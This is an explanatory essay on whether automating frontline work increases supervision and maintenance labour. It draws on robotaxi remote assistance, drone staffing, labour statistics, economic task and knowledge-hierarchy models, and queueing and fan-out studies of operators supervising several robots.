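# Does automating frontline tasks increase the demand for supervision and maintenance labour?

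## What the question means and how support work is counted

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines, and it usually leaves some human work around the machine. A taxi company that replaces its drivers with self-driving cars still needs a mechanic to repair them and someone in an office to help when a car cannot work out how to proceed. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, has remote helpers for this purpose. When a car requests help, the helper gives advice but does not steer, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The driver's job has gone, the helper's job is new, and the mechanic has a more complicated car to look after. Whether automation increases such support work in general, and by how much compared with the work it removes, has long been disputed.

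Claims that automating frontline tasks increases demand for supervision and maintenance labour vary in strength. Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* (2011) says most bluntly that systems built to reduce the need for human operators "require more manpower to support them". An unmanned aircraft needs several shifts of operators, maintainers and intelligence analysts on the ground. Industry makes a milder claim. Burleigh (2026), in *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*, reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company had not eliminated jobs in the cities where it had operated for a few years, and pointed to the technicians and fleet operators it needs. For AI agents, *The Agentic Economy* (2026) describes human work shifting from direct execution to supervision, coordination and audit.

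Each of these claims could be true without the others. The military claim implies that automation saves no labour, while Mawakana's concerns the number of jobs in a city. Work could shift from execution to supervision even if far fewer people were employed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a similar shift among office workers, but claims only that experiments point in that direction and that early adopters report it. It makes no claim about the labour market as a whole.

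### Frontline labour and support labour

Frontline labour is work that directly produces the output, such as fighting, driving, picking goods from shelves or writing code. Support labour is the work of supervising, monitoring, maintaining, repairing, supplying or checking frontline tasks. The boundary depends on the output in question. A mechanic at a taxi company does support labour, but the same mechanic in a repair garage does frontline labour, because the garage sells repairs.

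Many frontline jobs include some support work. A taxi driver shuts the door a passenger left open, wipes down the back seat and, by being there, discourages people from making a mess. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) describes how some Waymo passengers foul the cars without a driver to deter them, leaving depot workers to clean up. Some of the support labour that appears after automation therefore existed before it, but drivers did it during their shifts and nobody recorded it separately.

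The word "supervision" covers two activities that automation affects differently. One is the supervision of people. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics describes first-line factory supervisors as those who "supervise and coordinate the activities of other production workers". The number of these supervisors a firm needs depends on the size of its workforce and on the span of control, which is the number of people one manager supervises. If half the workers leave and the span of control stays the same, the firm needs half as many supervisors.

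Supervision means watching automated systems, answering their requests and stepping in when they fail. The labour this takes depends on how many machines are running and on fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once. Fan-out depends on the escalation rate, the fraction of an automated system's actions that it sends to a person.

Maintenance labour keeps equipment or software working and repairs it. Verification, which is checking whether finished work is correct and fit for use, is also support labour and is especially relevant where a machine produces documents or code. The oversight workforce consists of people whose job is to monitor, check, correct or stop AI systems.

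Official American projections differ enough between supervision and maintenance occupations that it is unwise to combine them too early. In *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of industrial machinery mechanics will grow by 16% between 2024 and 2034, from 439,600 to 510,300, and gives the spread of automated machinery as a reason. The bureau's projected growth for first-line production supervisors is 1.2%, as reproduced in workxyz's *First-Line Supervisors of Production and Operating Workers*. The bureau expects the number of machinery maintenance workers, who clean and lubricate machines and make minor repairs, to fall by 3% because mechanics are taking over their tasks and software that predicts breakdowns allows more efficient scheduling.

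Projections are weak evidence about automation, however, because they extend past relationships into the future. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has before.

### Share, intensity and total

"Support work is growing" can refer to an increase in any of three measures. The support share is support labour as a fraction of all labour. (Armed forces use a related figure, the tooth-to-tail ratio, which is the ratio of combat to support personnel.) Support intensity is the number of hours of support labour per unit of output, such as a taxi ride or a flying hour. Total support employment is the number of support jobs.

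A hypothetical firm has 90 frontline workers and 10 support workers. Automation halves the frontline workforce to 45 without changing the firm's output. The support share of the workforce rises from 10% to 18% (10 of 55 workers), although the firm has added no support jobs. The table compares this case with some others.

| Case | Output | Frontline workers | Support workers | Support share | Support workers per 100 units |
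|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Frontline halves, nothing else changes | 100 | 45 | 10 | 18% | 10 |
| The machines need five more support workers | 100 | 45 | 15 | 25% | 15 |
| Support becomes more efficient too | 100 | 45 | 8 | 15% | 8 |
| Output doubles and each unit needs less support | 200 | 90 | 15 | 14% | 7.5 |

Simple algebra explains the pattern. Let *f* be the frontline hours and *s* the support hours that go into one unit of output, and let *Q* be the quantity produced. Total support labour is *s* × *Q*, but the support share is *s* / (*s* + *f*), because *Q* cancels. If *f* falls and *s* stays the same, the share must rise. The share therefore nearly always rises when machines take over frontline work, so a rise is poor evidence that the machines have created support work. In the fourth row, the share rises even though two support workers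 have lost their jobs.

The last row includes a scale effect, which is the extra labour needed because automation lowers cost and so raises the quantity sold or used. Each unit takes 25% less support labour than before, but the firm employs 50% more support workers. At that lower intensity, total support employment rises only if output grows by more than a third.

None of these cases amounts to the autonomy paradox in its strong form. Even in the third row, 60 people do the work that 100 did before. The firm's support staff would have to grow from 10 to 55 for automation to save no labour at constant output.

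Published job forecasts often blur these distinctions. Burleigh cites a 2024 study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which forecast more than 114,000 new jobs from deploying 9 million autonomous vehicles over 15 years. That gross total includes jobs building the vehicles as well as jobs servicing them, and it does not subtract any driving jobs lost.

Support intensity is harder to find but often more useful. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any given time and provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 helper hours a week, or a little under two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting. This excludes mechanics, cleaners and other support workers, so it is only one component of the support intensity of a robotaxi ride.

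The escalation rate cannot stand in for intensity, because the cases a machine passes to people are often the hard ones. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, works this out for the legal, security and purchasing reviews that companies carry out before they buy or build software. Suppose software handles 80% of the cases and sends people the other 20%, which took twice as long as the average case even before automation. Those cases made up 40% of the original work. If each now takes 50% longer, they use 60% of the original hours, not counting time spent spot-checking routine cases or updating the software.

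Canale also takes a hypothetical organisation with 140 full-time reviewers, holds the escalated cases fixed, and varies the effort per case and the time spent on review, rework and upkeep. The staff required ranges from about 44 to about 169. The inputs are assumptions, so the range is not a prediction about real offices, but it shows that one system can save labour while another with the same escalation rate does not.

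### Three traps in counting

#### Support on someone else's payroll

Employment statistics count workers under the company that employs them, so a count of Waymo's employees would miss the people who charge, clean and repair its cars in cities where other companies run its depots. According to Axios' *Hertz's next act* (2026), Avis Budget Group runs the depot in Dallas, Moove runs those in Phoenix and Miami, and Avomo runs those in Austin, Atlanta and Madrid.

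National figures count only some of this work. The payroll survey behind the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics* excludes the unincorporated self-employed. Fortune (2026) relates that tow-truck drivers in Los Angeles have reported earning up to $24 for closing the door of a stranded Waymo. The survey would leave out a driver who is self-employed and unincorporated, and would count one on a towing firm's payroll under towing. U.S. figures also exclude remote helpers who work overseas, as about half of Waymo's do, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

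Support work can also fall to people who already have another job. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours observing delivery robots in two districts of Seoul and interviewed staff at 15 businesses that used them. Human couriers had come into the shops to collect orders. With robots, shop staff had to carry the food outside, load it, split large orders between machines and watch a separate app. This extra work would not change a count of jobs unless the shops hired someone.

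The same problem can create a false decline in support work. A factory that contracts out its maintenance lowers its own support share without removing any work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that only half of the 538,300 U.S. jobs for machinery mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights are in manufacturing, and a tenth are in specialised repair firms.

The official categories also do not separate frontline work from support work. In April 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics classed 8.77 million of American manufacturing's 12.6 million employees as production and nonsupervisory. That group includes mechanics, inspectors, cleaners, guards and working supervisors, so the remaining 30% does not measure the support share.

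#### Support that a system needs only while it is new

Cheon and Shin found that, in a delivery robot trial in Seoul, operators in ordinary clothes followed the robots along their routes, took over when something went wrong and manually drove them to their waiting places each morning. A delivery robot may save no labour during such a trial, but counting labour at that stage would not show how many operators a mature service needs.

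The end of the trial is sometimes hard to identify, though. By early 2020 human drivers had sat behind the wheel for almost all of Waymo's 20 million test miles, and the company had signed a multi-year contract with Transdev, a transport firm, to supply more of them. Waymo said it needed them as it expanded into new areas, according to Claims Journal (2020). A company that keeps expanding keeps needing start-up labour. Canale reports the initial set-up separately and counts recurring adaptation as upkeep, which seems fairest.

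Small scale has a similar effect. In one of Canale's invented examples, a review system needs 66 hours of human upkeep a month. Spread over five reviews, the upkeep comes to 13 hours each, and total human work is 45% higher than in the manual process. Spread over 95 reviews, it comes to 0.7 hours each, and total human work is 7% lower than in the manual process.

#### Systems that do different jobs

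A fair comparison of staffing with and without automation fixes the output and its quality, then counts everyone who contributes on both sides, including those who handle exceptions, redo faulty work or work for suppliers. Navy Matters (2023), a blog on naval affairs, claims that unmanned systems take more manpower. As proof, it quotes an American general who put the ratio of people to aircraft at roughly 1.5 to 1 in crewed aviation, and said that about ten people are needed to operate one drone at any given time. The two figures probably count different staff, because 1.5 people can hardly include the mechanics who keep a fighter flying. The aircraft also do different work. A surveillance drone produces video that analysts must study, and an air force that wanted the same video from crewed aircraft would need analysts as well.

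### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can identify the conditions under which share, intensity or total will rise, but not whether those conditions hold. Experiments on fan-out measure how many machines one person can handle in a controlled task, but they exclude repair work. Military and occupational records cover long periods and large populations, but they give shares and totals, seldom output, and many things besides automation affect these figures. Studies of firms can compare those that adopted robots with those that did not, but they miss support work that moves to a contractor. Companies hold the best data on intensity but disclose it selectively. All seven autonomous vehicle companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote helpers intervene. A study's design can matter as much as its data. Montanari and Adelman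 (1987), in *The Administrative Component of Organizations and the Ratchet Effect*, point out that in research on administrative staff, comparisons of different organisations at one date appear to disagree with studies that follow the same organisations over time. The studies over time indicate a ratchet, in which administration expands as an organisation grows but does not contract to match when the organisation shrinks.

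## What economic theory predicts

Economists usually analyse automation by dividing production into tasks and asking whether people or machines perform each one. This approach gives fairly precise conditions under which support employment rises or falls, but economists have to measure whether a particular industry meets them.

### The task model

Much later work builds on *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which separates three effects of technology on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the work lost when machines take over tasks that people used to perform. The productivity effect is the work gained when cheaper production leads customers to buy more, so that the tasks people still perform expand along with output. The reinstatement effect is the work gained when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

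Support tasks can fall under any of these headings. When a taxi company switches to self-driving cars, the remote helper's job is reinstatement, because human drivers needed no such help. The company's mechanics already repaired cars, but if lower fares bring more rides, the productivity effect gives them more work. If software takes over the planning of repairs, it displaces labour at the depot too.

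In the model, support work can also be automated. *Tasks at Work* (2026), a newer statement of the framework, lists quality control and inventory management among the tasks involved in making a smartphone, alongside chip manufacturing and assembly. Firms can assign any of these tasks to people, machines or both. Automating one task may therefore create work for people that is itself automated later.

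Reinstatement is what people usually mean when they say that machines create support jobs. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review, gives the example of office computers, which created work in programming, data management, and hardware and software maintenance. It adds that such jobs can appear elsewhere in the supply chain.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. That figure covers all new titles, so it does not show how much of the new work was support. How soon new jobs follow a new technology is also uncertain. In the same data, titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of labour in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000, which would fit a delay of about two decades between the first mass-market computers and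 the jobs they created. But in an earlier count by Lin, which used different lists of titles, the share fell from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before their paper partly to weaker reinstatement, so new tasks do not automatically replace the old ones.

### When total support employment grows

Total support labour is support intensity multiplied by output, so for small changes, its percentage change is approximately the percentage change in intensity plus the percentage change in output.

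Output depends on price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If firms pass all their savings on to customers, price falls by the same percentage as cost, and total support employment grows when

% change in support intensity + (elasticity × % fall in cost) > 0.

If each unit of output needs more support labour than before, support employment grows even when customers hardly respond to the lower price. If each unit needs less, support employment grows only if sales rise enough to offset the reduction. For example, if support labour per unit falls by 2% and cost falls by 4%, support employment rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 0.5.

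Percentage changes can be added only when they are small, so larger changes need to be calculated with ratios. Let *s* be support intensity, *c* unit cost and *ε* the elasticity, with subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after automation. If *ε* is constant, support labour is multiplied by (*s*₁/*s*₀) × (*c*₀/*c*₁)^*ε*.

Automation can increase the demand for support labour while reducing total labour. For example, suppose a product requires 10 hours of frontline labour and 1 hour of support labour per unit, and every hour costs the same. A unit then costs 11 hours' pay. After automation, it requires 2 frontline hours, 1.5 support hours and machinery that costs as much as 3 hours of labour, so the cost falls to 6.5 hours' pay. If the price falls in proportion to the cost and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, output rises by 30%. Support labour rises by 95%, because there are 30% more units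 and each needs 50% more support. Total labour falls by 59%, and the support share of labour rises from 9% to 43%.

If automation also makes support more efficient, so that a unit needs only half an hour of it, the cost falls to 5.5, half the original. At the same elasticity, output rises by 41%, but support labour falls by 29%. The support share still more than doubles, to 20%. The table shows both versions, starting from 100 units, with a higher elasticity for comparison.

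| Case | Elasticity | Output | Support hours | Total labour hours | Support share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | – | 100 | 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
| Support rises to 1.5 hours per unit | 0.5 | 130 | 195 | 455 | 43% |
| Support rises to 1.5 hours per unit | 2 | 286 | 430 | 1,002 | 43% |
| Support falls to 0.5 hours per unit | 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 354 | 20% |
| Support falls to 0.5 hours per unit | 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 707 | 20% |

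If support falls to half an hour per unit, support intensity and cost both halve, so support employment grows only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. Total employment is much harder to preserve. Even with 1.5 hours of support per unit, keeping total labour at 1,100 hours would require an elasticity of about 2.2.

The assumption that firms pass on their savings is reasonable where competition is strong, but a firm with few rivals may keep some of the money. If the firm in the example passed on only half of its saving, the price would fall to 8.75, output would rise by 12% and support labour by 68%. The elasticity is also higher for a single firm than for its industry, because a firm that cuts its price takes customers from competitors. Estimates from robot-adopting firms therefore tend to overstate how much a whole industry would expand.

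Cost also limits how much support labour automation can create. In the example, frontline labour and machinery together cost 5 hours' pay per unit, so support could grow to 6 hours before automation cost as much as the manual process. At that point, a unit would still take only 8 hours of labour instead of 11. The strong form of the autonomy paradox, in which automation saves no labour at constant output, therefore cannot arise for a firm that automates to save money, pays everyone the same and has to pay for its machines. It can arise if support workers are paid much less than frontline workers, if the firm misjudges its costs, or if the buyer has another aim. For example, an air force may accept more labour per flight to keep pilots out of danger.

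### Why the remaining human tasks can gain value

The growth condition concerns the number of hours worked. A separate body of theory, on the value of each hour of the remaining work, gives some reason to expect supervision and checking to become more valuable as machines improve.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can reduce the value of the whole product. (The O-ring was the faulty seal that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.) In a simple version, a product requires ten steps and is worthless unless all ten succeed. If people get each step right 90% of the time, the product succeeds 35% of the time. If machines take over nine of the steps and get each right 99% of the time, the success rate rises to 82%. Suppose the step left to people is a safety test. Accurate testing becomes more valuable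 after automation because the other steps fail less often. Raising the test's accuracy from 90% to 99% would have added 3.5 percentage points to the success rate before automation, but adds 8.2 points afterwards.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to this account. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide among five tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the five qualities multiplied together. Two hours on each task gives an output of 32. If machines perform four of the tasks at the same quality and the worker spends all ten hours on the fifth, output rises to 160. If the machines' quality were 30% lower than the worker's had been, output would be about 38, still above the original 32.

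This result depends on quality rising in proportion to the time spent on a task, which is doubtful for much support work. Someone who spends ten hours checking a short contract is unlikely to do it five times as well as someone who spends two. Even if each hour of work becomes more valuable, employers may not want more hours. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day until automation lets them make ten. If customers still want only about ten calculators a day, nine of the workers lose their jobs.

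Weak-link models extend the idea to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. With two tasks, output is 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the amounts of each. If both are 10, output is 5. Raising *a* tenfold raises output only to 9.1, and however large *a* gets, output stays below 10. If machines do more and more of *a* while people supervise them by doing *b*, supervision becomes the limit on output, and an increasing share of income goes to supervisors.

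That holds only while supervision remains a human task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have occurred. Most of the gain came from giving machines additional tasks, including some that had previously been bottlenecks. (The estimate relies on an AI system's judgement of which tasks firms had automated in each year, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

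Workers whose tasks are automated can also crowd into the remaining tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models machines that improve as they collect data, better machines push wages up while this crowding pushes them down. When tasks are strong complements, the two effects cancel exactly in the long run and wages stagnate. Skilled workers may do better. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) argue in *The Remainder Effect* that automation raises the return to skill on the tasks people still do.

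Work on the tasks left after automation need not become a separate support job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a hospital where AI has begun to read scans. The hospital might ask its radiologists to monitor the AI as well as consult with other doctors, or it might hire a specialist to monitor it. The amount of oversight could be the same either way, but only hiring the specialist would add to a count of support jobs.

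The O-ring argument fails once machines can do the support tasks too. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, shows that automating some steps of a complex task increases demand for human work on the other steps, whereas automating all of them reduces it. Firms also have an unusually strong incentive to automate the last remaining task. In Imas's example, automating one task costs $10 million. A firm that automates one of a job's 20 tasks must still pay a worker to do the other 19, but a firm that automates the only task left can remove the job and save the whole salary. A support task that limits output is therefore valuable to the worker who does it, but the firm also has a strong reason to automate it.

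How long this takes is uncertain. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He expects large economic gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Jones and Tonetti present two scenarios. The faster one assumes that AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, and machines reach that point around 2060. The slower one continues the historical pattern, and annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, when people still do essential tasks.

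### How many problem-solvers machines need

Models of knowledge hierarchies deal more directly with how many people support each machine. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explained why many firms have layers. In the model, production workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare or difficult ones to specialists, who can then concentrate on problems that need their knowledge.

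Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this model. A worker's knowledge, *z*, is the fraction of problems that the worker can solve alone. The remaining fraction, 1 − *z*, goes to a "solver", who spends *h* units of time on each problem, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support *n* workers, where

*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*)).

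If the workers are machines, 1 − *z* is the escalation rate and *n* is the fan-out. When *h* is 0.1, one person can support 50 machines if the machines solve 80% of problems, and 100 if they solve 90%.

The effect of automation then depends on whether the machine solves a larger share of problems than the worker it replaces. If a machine that solves 80% of problems replaces a worker who solved 90%, the same volume of work needs twice as many solvers. A machine that solves 95% would halve the number, and the firm would need more solvers than before only if its volume of work more than doubled. This assumes that *h* stays the same. If the cases left for people are harder than average, as in Canale's example, *h* rises and fan-out falls.

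Ide and Talamàs then model a whole economy in which people can change occupations. They call an AI "basic" if it knows about as much as people who did routine work before it arrived. Such an AI makes routine work cheap, which increases the demand for solvers and draws people into problem-solving. An "advanced" AI, which knows about as much as the former solvers, makes advice cheap and moves people back into routine work.

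The shift can be large. In one of their examples, people's knowledge ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and *h* is 0.5, which implies that about 24% of people are solvers before AI. An AI with knowledge of 0.425 raises the proportion to about 47%. An AI with knowledge of 0.85 lowers it to at most 15%, because in the model nobody who knows less than the AI works as a solver. Demand for human problem-solvers can therefore rise in the early stages of a technology and fall later, even if the technology's purpose doesn't change.

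These are shares of a population in which everyone has a job, because Ide and Talamàs assume there is always more work than people and AI together can do. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) examines what happens when computing power exceeds the available work. If the AI can work without people, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. Those who know more stay on to handle the exceptions, and their number shrinks as the AI improves. If every piece of work still requires a person, for legal or practical reasons, there is no unemployment and human time limits how much work gets done. Garicano puts radiology in this category because liability and the variety of real cases have kept a doctor involved and demand for radiologists is at a record high.

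The supply of work is not fixed, however. Turning a messy need into something an AI can do involves specifying the job, providing data, verifying the result and making it safe to pay for. Garicano shows that firms keep creating such work as long as this preparation costs less than the value the AI produces. Much of the preparation is support labour. Cheaper verification would therefore reduce support intensity, but it would also make more jobs worth giving to an AI, so total support labour could move either way. (Some other models go further and make human verification the main constraint on the economy.)

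Ranking people and machines on a single scale of knowledge is a considerable simplification. *The Turing Valley* (2024) assumes that they have different kinds of knowledge, so each can solve problems that the other cannot. A firm may then gain from human solvers even if its AI solves more problems overall, and some problems require both working together. In this model, people keep a place in the hierarchy as long as they can solve some problems that machines cannot, which could remain true even as machines improve.

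Supervisors also coordinate work, which requires a different skill from solving hard problems. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a numerical example in which teams of coders and writers are most productive with six members. Adding a coordinator, who is poor at both coding and writing, raises the most productive size to seven, and the coordinator earns more than three times what they would earn working alone. Imas and colleagues argue that current AI agents coordinate badly, which helps explain the steady or rising demand for experienced managers even as firms cut layers of management. But if AI agents become good enough at coordination that a larger team always produces more per member, large AI-heavy firms can replace human ones quite suddenly, and demand for human coordinators would then fall with little warning.

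### Why the scale effect fades

Much of the case for growing support employment rests on people buying more as prices fall, but they do not do so indefinitely. Bessen, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, notes that employment in textiles, steel and car manufacturing grew strongly for many decades while productivity rose very rapidly, and declined only later. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, uses two centuries of American data on the three industries to argue that the main change was in demand. At first the products were expensive and many people wanted more than they could afford, so each price cut increased sales greatly. Once most buyers had what they wanted, further price cuts had little effect on sales.

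Bessen's argument concerns all the jobs in an industry, but it can be applied to support labour using the growth condition. Suppose that each round of automation halves both the cost of a product and the support each unit needs. While the elasticity of demand is 1.5, a round increases support employment by 41%. If demand then becomes saturated and the elasticity drops to 0.5, the same improvement cuts support employment by 29%, returning it to its original level. A third round leaves it 29% below that level.

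Rising support intensity can delay the decline but cannot prevent it indefinitely. Customers' spending pays for support workers, and when the elasticity is below 1, each price cut reduces that spending. In the earlier example where support rises to 1.5 hours per unit, support wages rise from 100 to 195 hours' pay while the industry's revenue falls from 1,100 to 846. Support wages can still grow, but they must come out of this shrinking revenue.

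Demand for different products saturates at different times, so some industries can expand while others contract. Bessen therefore expects automation to cause difficult moves between industries more than mass unemployment. A mechanic might lose work in a saturated industry while another industry is short of mechanics, but the new job could require different skills.

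## How many machines one person can supervise: models and experiments

In the knowledge-hierarchy model, fan-out (the number of machines one person can supervise) depends on the share of problems a machine cannot solve. Robotics researchers instead calculate fan-out from time, which is easier to measure, and have compared their calculations with people's performance supervising several robots or drones at once.

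### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build the formula from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again, including the time spent understanding the problem and deciding what to do. If *N* is neglect time and *I* is interaction time, each robot takes up a fraction *I* / (*N* + *I*) of the person's time, so the number of robots that one person can supervise is

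fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I* = *N* / *I* + 1.

A robot that works for 55 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention takes up a twelfth of a person's time, so its fan-out is 12. An ordinary car needs its driver's attention almost constantly, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is about 1.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach an obstacle, but it gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that can work alone for long periods if its operator writes its instructions in formal logic, which could take so long that fan-out falls. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings, because a robot gets stuck more often where there are more obstacles. A fan-out measured in one city may therefore be wrong for another.

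An operator can use the time when a robot needs no attention for work other than supervising more robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat this "neglect time" as a guide to how much other work of any kind the operator can do. Supervision may then become a small part of an existing job, as it did for the shop staff who loaded delivery robots in Seoul.

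### Why twelve machines are too many for one attendant

One person can keep up with 12 such machines only if they stop one at a time. Sometimes several stop at once, and some have to wait for attention. Factories faced this problem, known as machine interference, long before they had robots. Palm in the 1940s, and Benson and Cox in 1951, worked out the mathematics for attendants who each look after several automatic machines. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a textbook chapter on production systems, sets out the standard model.

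Suppose that machines run for 55 minutes on average and take 5 minutes on average to put right, with both times varying randomly. Let *p*ₖ be the proportion of time in which exactly *k* machines are running. When *k* − 1 are running, the attendant restores one at a rate of 1/5 per minute. When *k* are running, one of them stops at a rate of *k*/55 per minute. In the long run these two flows must balance, so

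*p*ₖ₋₁ × 1/5 = *p*ₖ × *k*/55, which gives *p*ₖ = *p*ₖ₋₁ × 11/*k*.

Each *p*ₖ is therefore proportional to 11ᵏ/*k*!. For 12 machines, 11ᵏ/*k*! sums to about 41,235 over *k* = 0 to 12 and is about 6,552 at *k* = 12, so all 12 machines are running 6,552/41,235 = 15.9% of the time. The attendant is idle then and busy the other 84.1% of the time.

An attendant who is busy 84.1% of the time completes about 10 repairs an hour. A machine runs for an average of 55 minutes after each repair, so an average of 0.841 × 11 = 9.25 machines are running at any time. If no machine had to wait for repair, the average would be 11, so the firm loses about 16% of its possible output. Machines wait an average of 11 minutes for a repair that takes 5 minutes.

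The same calculation for other numbers of machines shows how quickly the waiting grows.

| Machines per attendant | Attendant busy | Machines running on average | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48% | 5.2 | 2.9 minutes |
| 8 | 62% | 6.8 | 4.8 minutes |
| 12 | 84% | 9.3 | 11.3 minutes |
| 18 | 99% | 10.8 | 31.3 minutes |

Going from 12 machines to 18 adds only 1.6 running machines, because most of the extra ones wait in the queue. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a stopped machine costs. A factory with cheap machines and expensive attendants might accept long waits, but a taxi company could hardly leave a car in the middle of a junction for half an hour. A firm that needs quick responses therefore has to pay for idle time. With six machines, the attendant is idle more than half the time.

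### Sharing attendants across a fleet

Attendants waste less time if they work as a team, because none stands idle while a colleague has a queue. *Machine-repairmen problem* gives an example with 60 machines and ten repairers, in which each machine runs for two days on average, takes half a day to repair and makes one part per day of running. If each repairer looks after six machines, the factory makes 35.3 parts a day. If all ten share all 60 machines, it makes 39.7, or 12% more.

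A firm can use this gain to employ fewer people instead. With the 55-minute and 5-minute averages, an attendant working alone can look after eight machines with an average wait of 4.8 minutes. Five attendants sharing 60 machines, or 12 each, have the same average wait. Without sharing, the firm would need seven or eight attendants. Adding a sixth attendant to the shared team would cut the wait to about a minute and a half.

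Support staff can therefore grow more slowly than the number of machines while a fleet is small, but this advantage runs out as the fleet grows. In *The Repairman Problem Revisited*, Crampes and Renault (2015) prove that in a very large fleet the efficient number of repairers is a fixed fraction of the number of machines. In the notation used here, that fraction is *I* / (*N* + *I*), or one in 12, which is the reciprocal of the fan-out formula. The fan-out formula thus gives a limit that large teams approach when they share machines, but that an attendant working alone never reaches. To keep 110 machines running at any time, a large firm would need about 120 machines and ten attendants, and to keep 1,100 running it would need about ten times as many of both. Beyond that point, support intensity falls only if the machines run longer unattended or the attendants deal with them faster.

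Sharing also works badly when machines stop together. Crampes and Renault assume that failures are independent, but a lost phone signal or a faulty software update can stop much of a fleet at once. If half of the 60 machines stopped at the same moment, five attendants taking 5 minutes per machine would need half an hour to restart them all. To reach every machine within 5 minutes, the firm would need 15 attendants, who would be busy only about a third of the time on an ordinary day. A team can also share only the machines its members can reach, so a remote helper can assist a car in any city, but a mechanic has to be in the same depot.

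### Whether people match the formula

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the formula with races. Eight people each had 18 simulated robots to search a maze for ten targets, and the fastest won cash prizes. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off, and the most capable planned routes around the obstacles they could detect. On average, participants kept 1.5 of the simplest robots working at a time, 2.9 of the bouncing robots and 5.1 of the planning robots. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the figure for the planning robots rose to 9.1.

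If the formula is right, interaction time should be the same for all three types, because participants controlled them through the same screen. Olsen and Wood could not directly observe the thinking that interaction time includes, so they estimated interaction time by dividing how long a robot stayed active after each command by the number of robots the person kept active. The differences between the three types were small enough to be due to chance. This supports the formula only indirectly, because Olsen and Wood used the formula itself to calculate the interaction times.

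Olsen and Wood also lowered the screen's resolution so that participants had to scroll around the maze. Interaction time rose by between 25% and 46%, and participants kept only four planning robots working instead of five. The interface also matters when people supervise automated vehicles. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, gave 23 participants up to four simultaneous requests from vehicles and compared three ways of guiding them. Participants resolved the fewest requests when they had to guide a vehicle along a trajectory, and most preferred to plan a path for it.

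Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time from the robot alone, by placing it at a random point in the maze and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. These estimates were consistently too high because people in the races stepped in earlier, when they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot to get past a small obstacle.

Supervisors also lose time when they fail to notice that a machine needs them, which the queueing model ignores. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added several kinds of waiting to a model of one operator controlling several drones. This reduced the predicted number of drones an operator could handle by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what each drone is doing. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for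 exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Reductions of that size would cut a fan-out of 12 to about eight with the highly automated drones, or four in the worst case.

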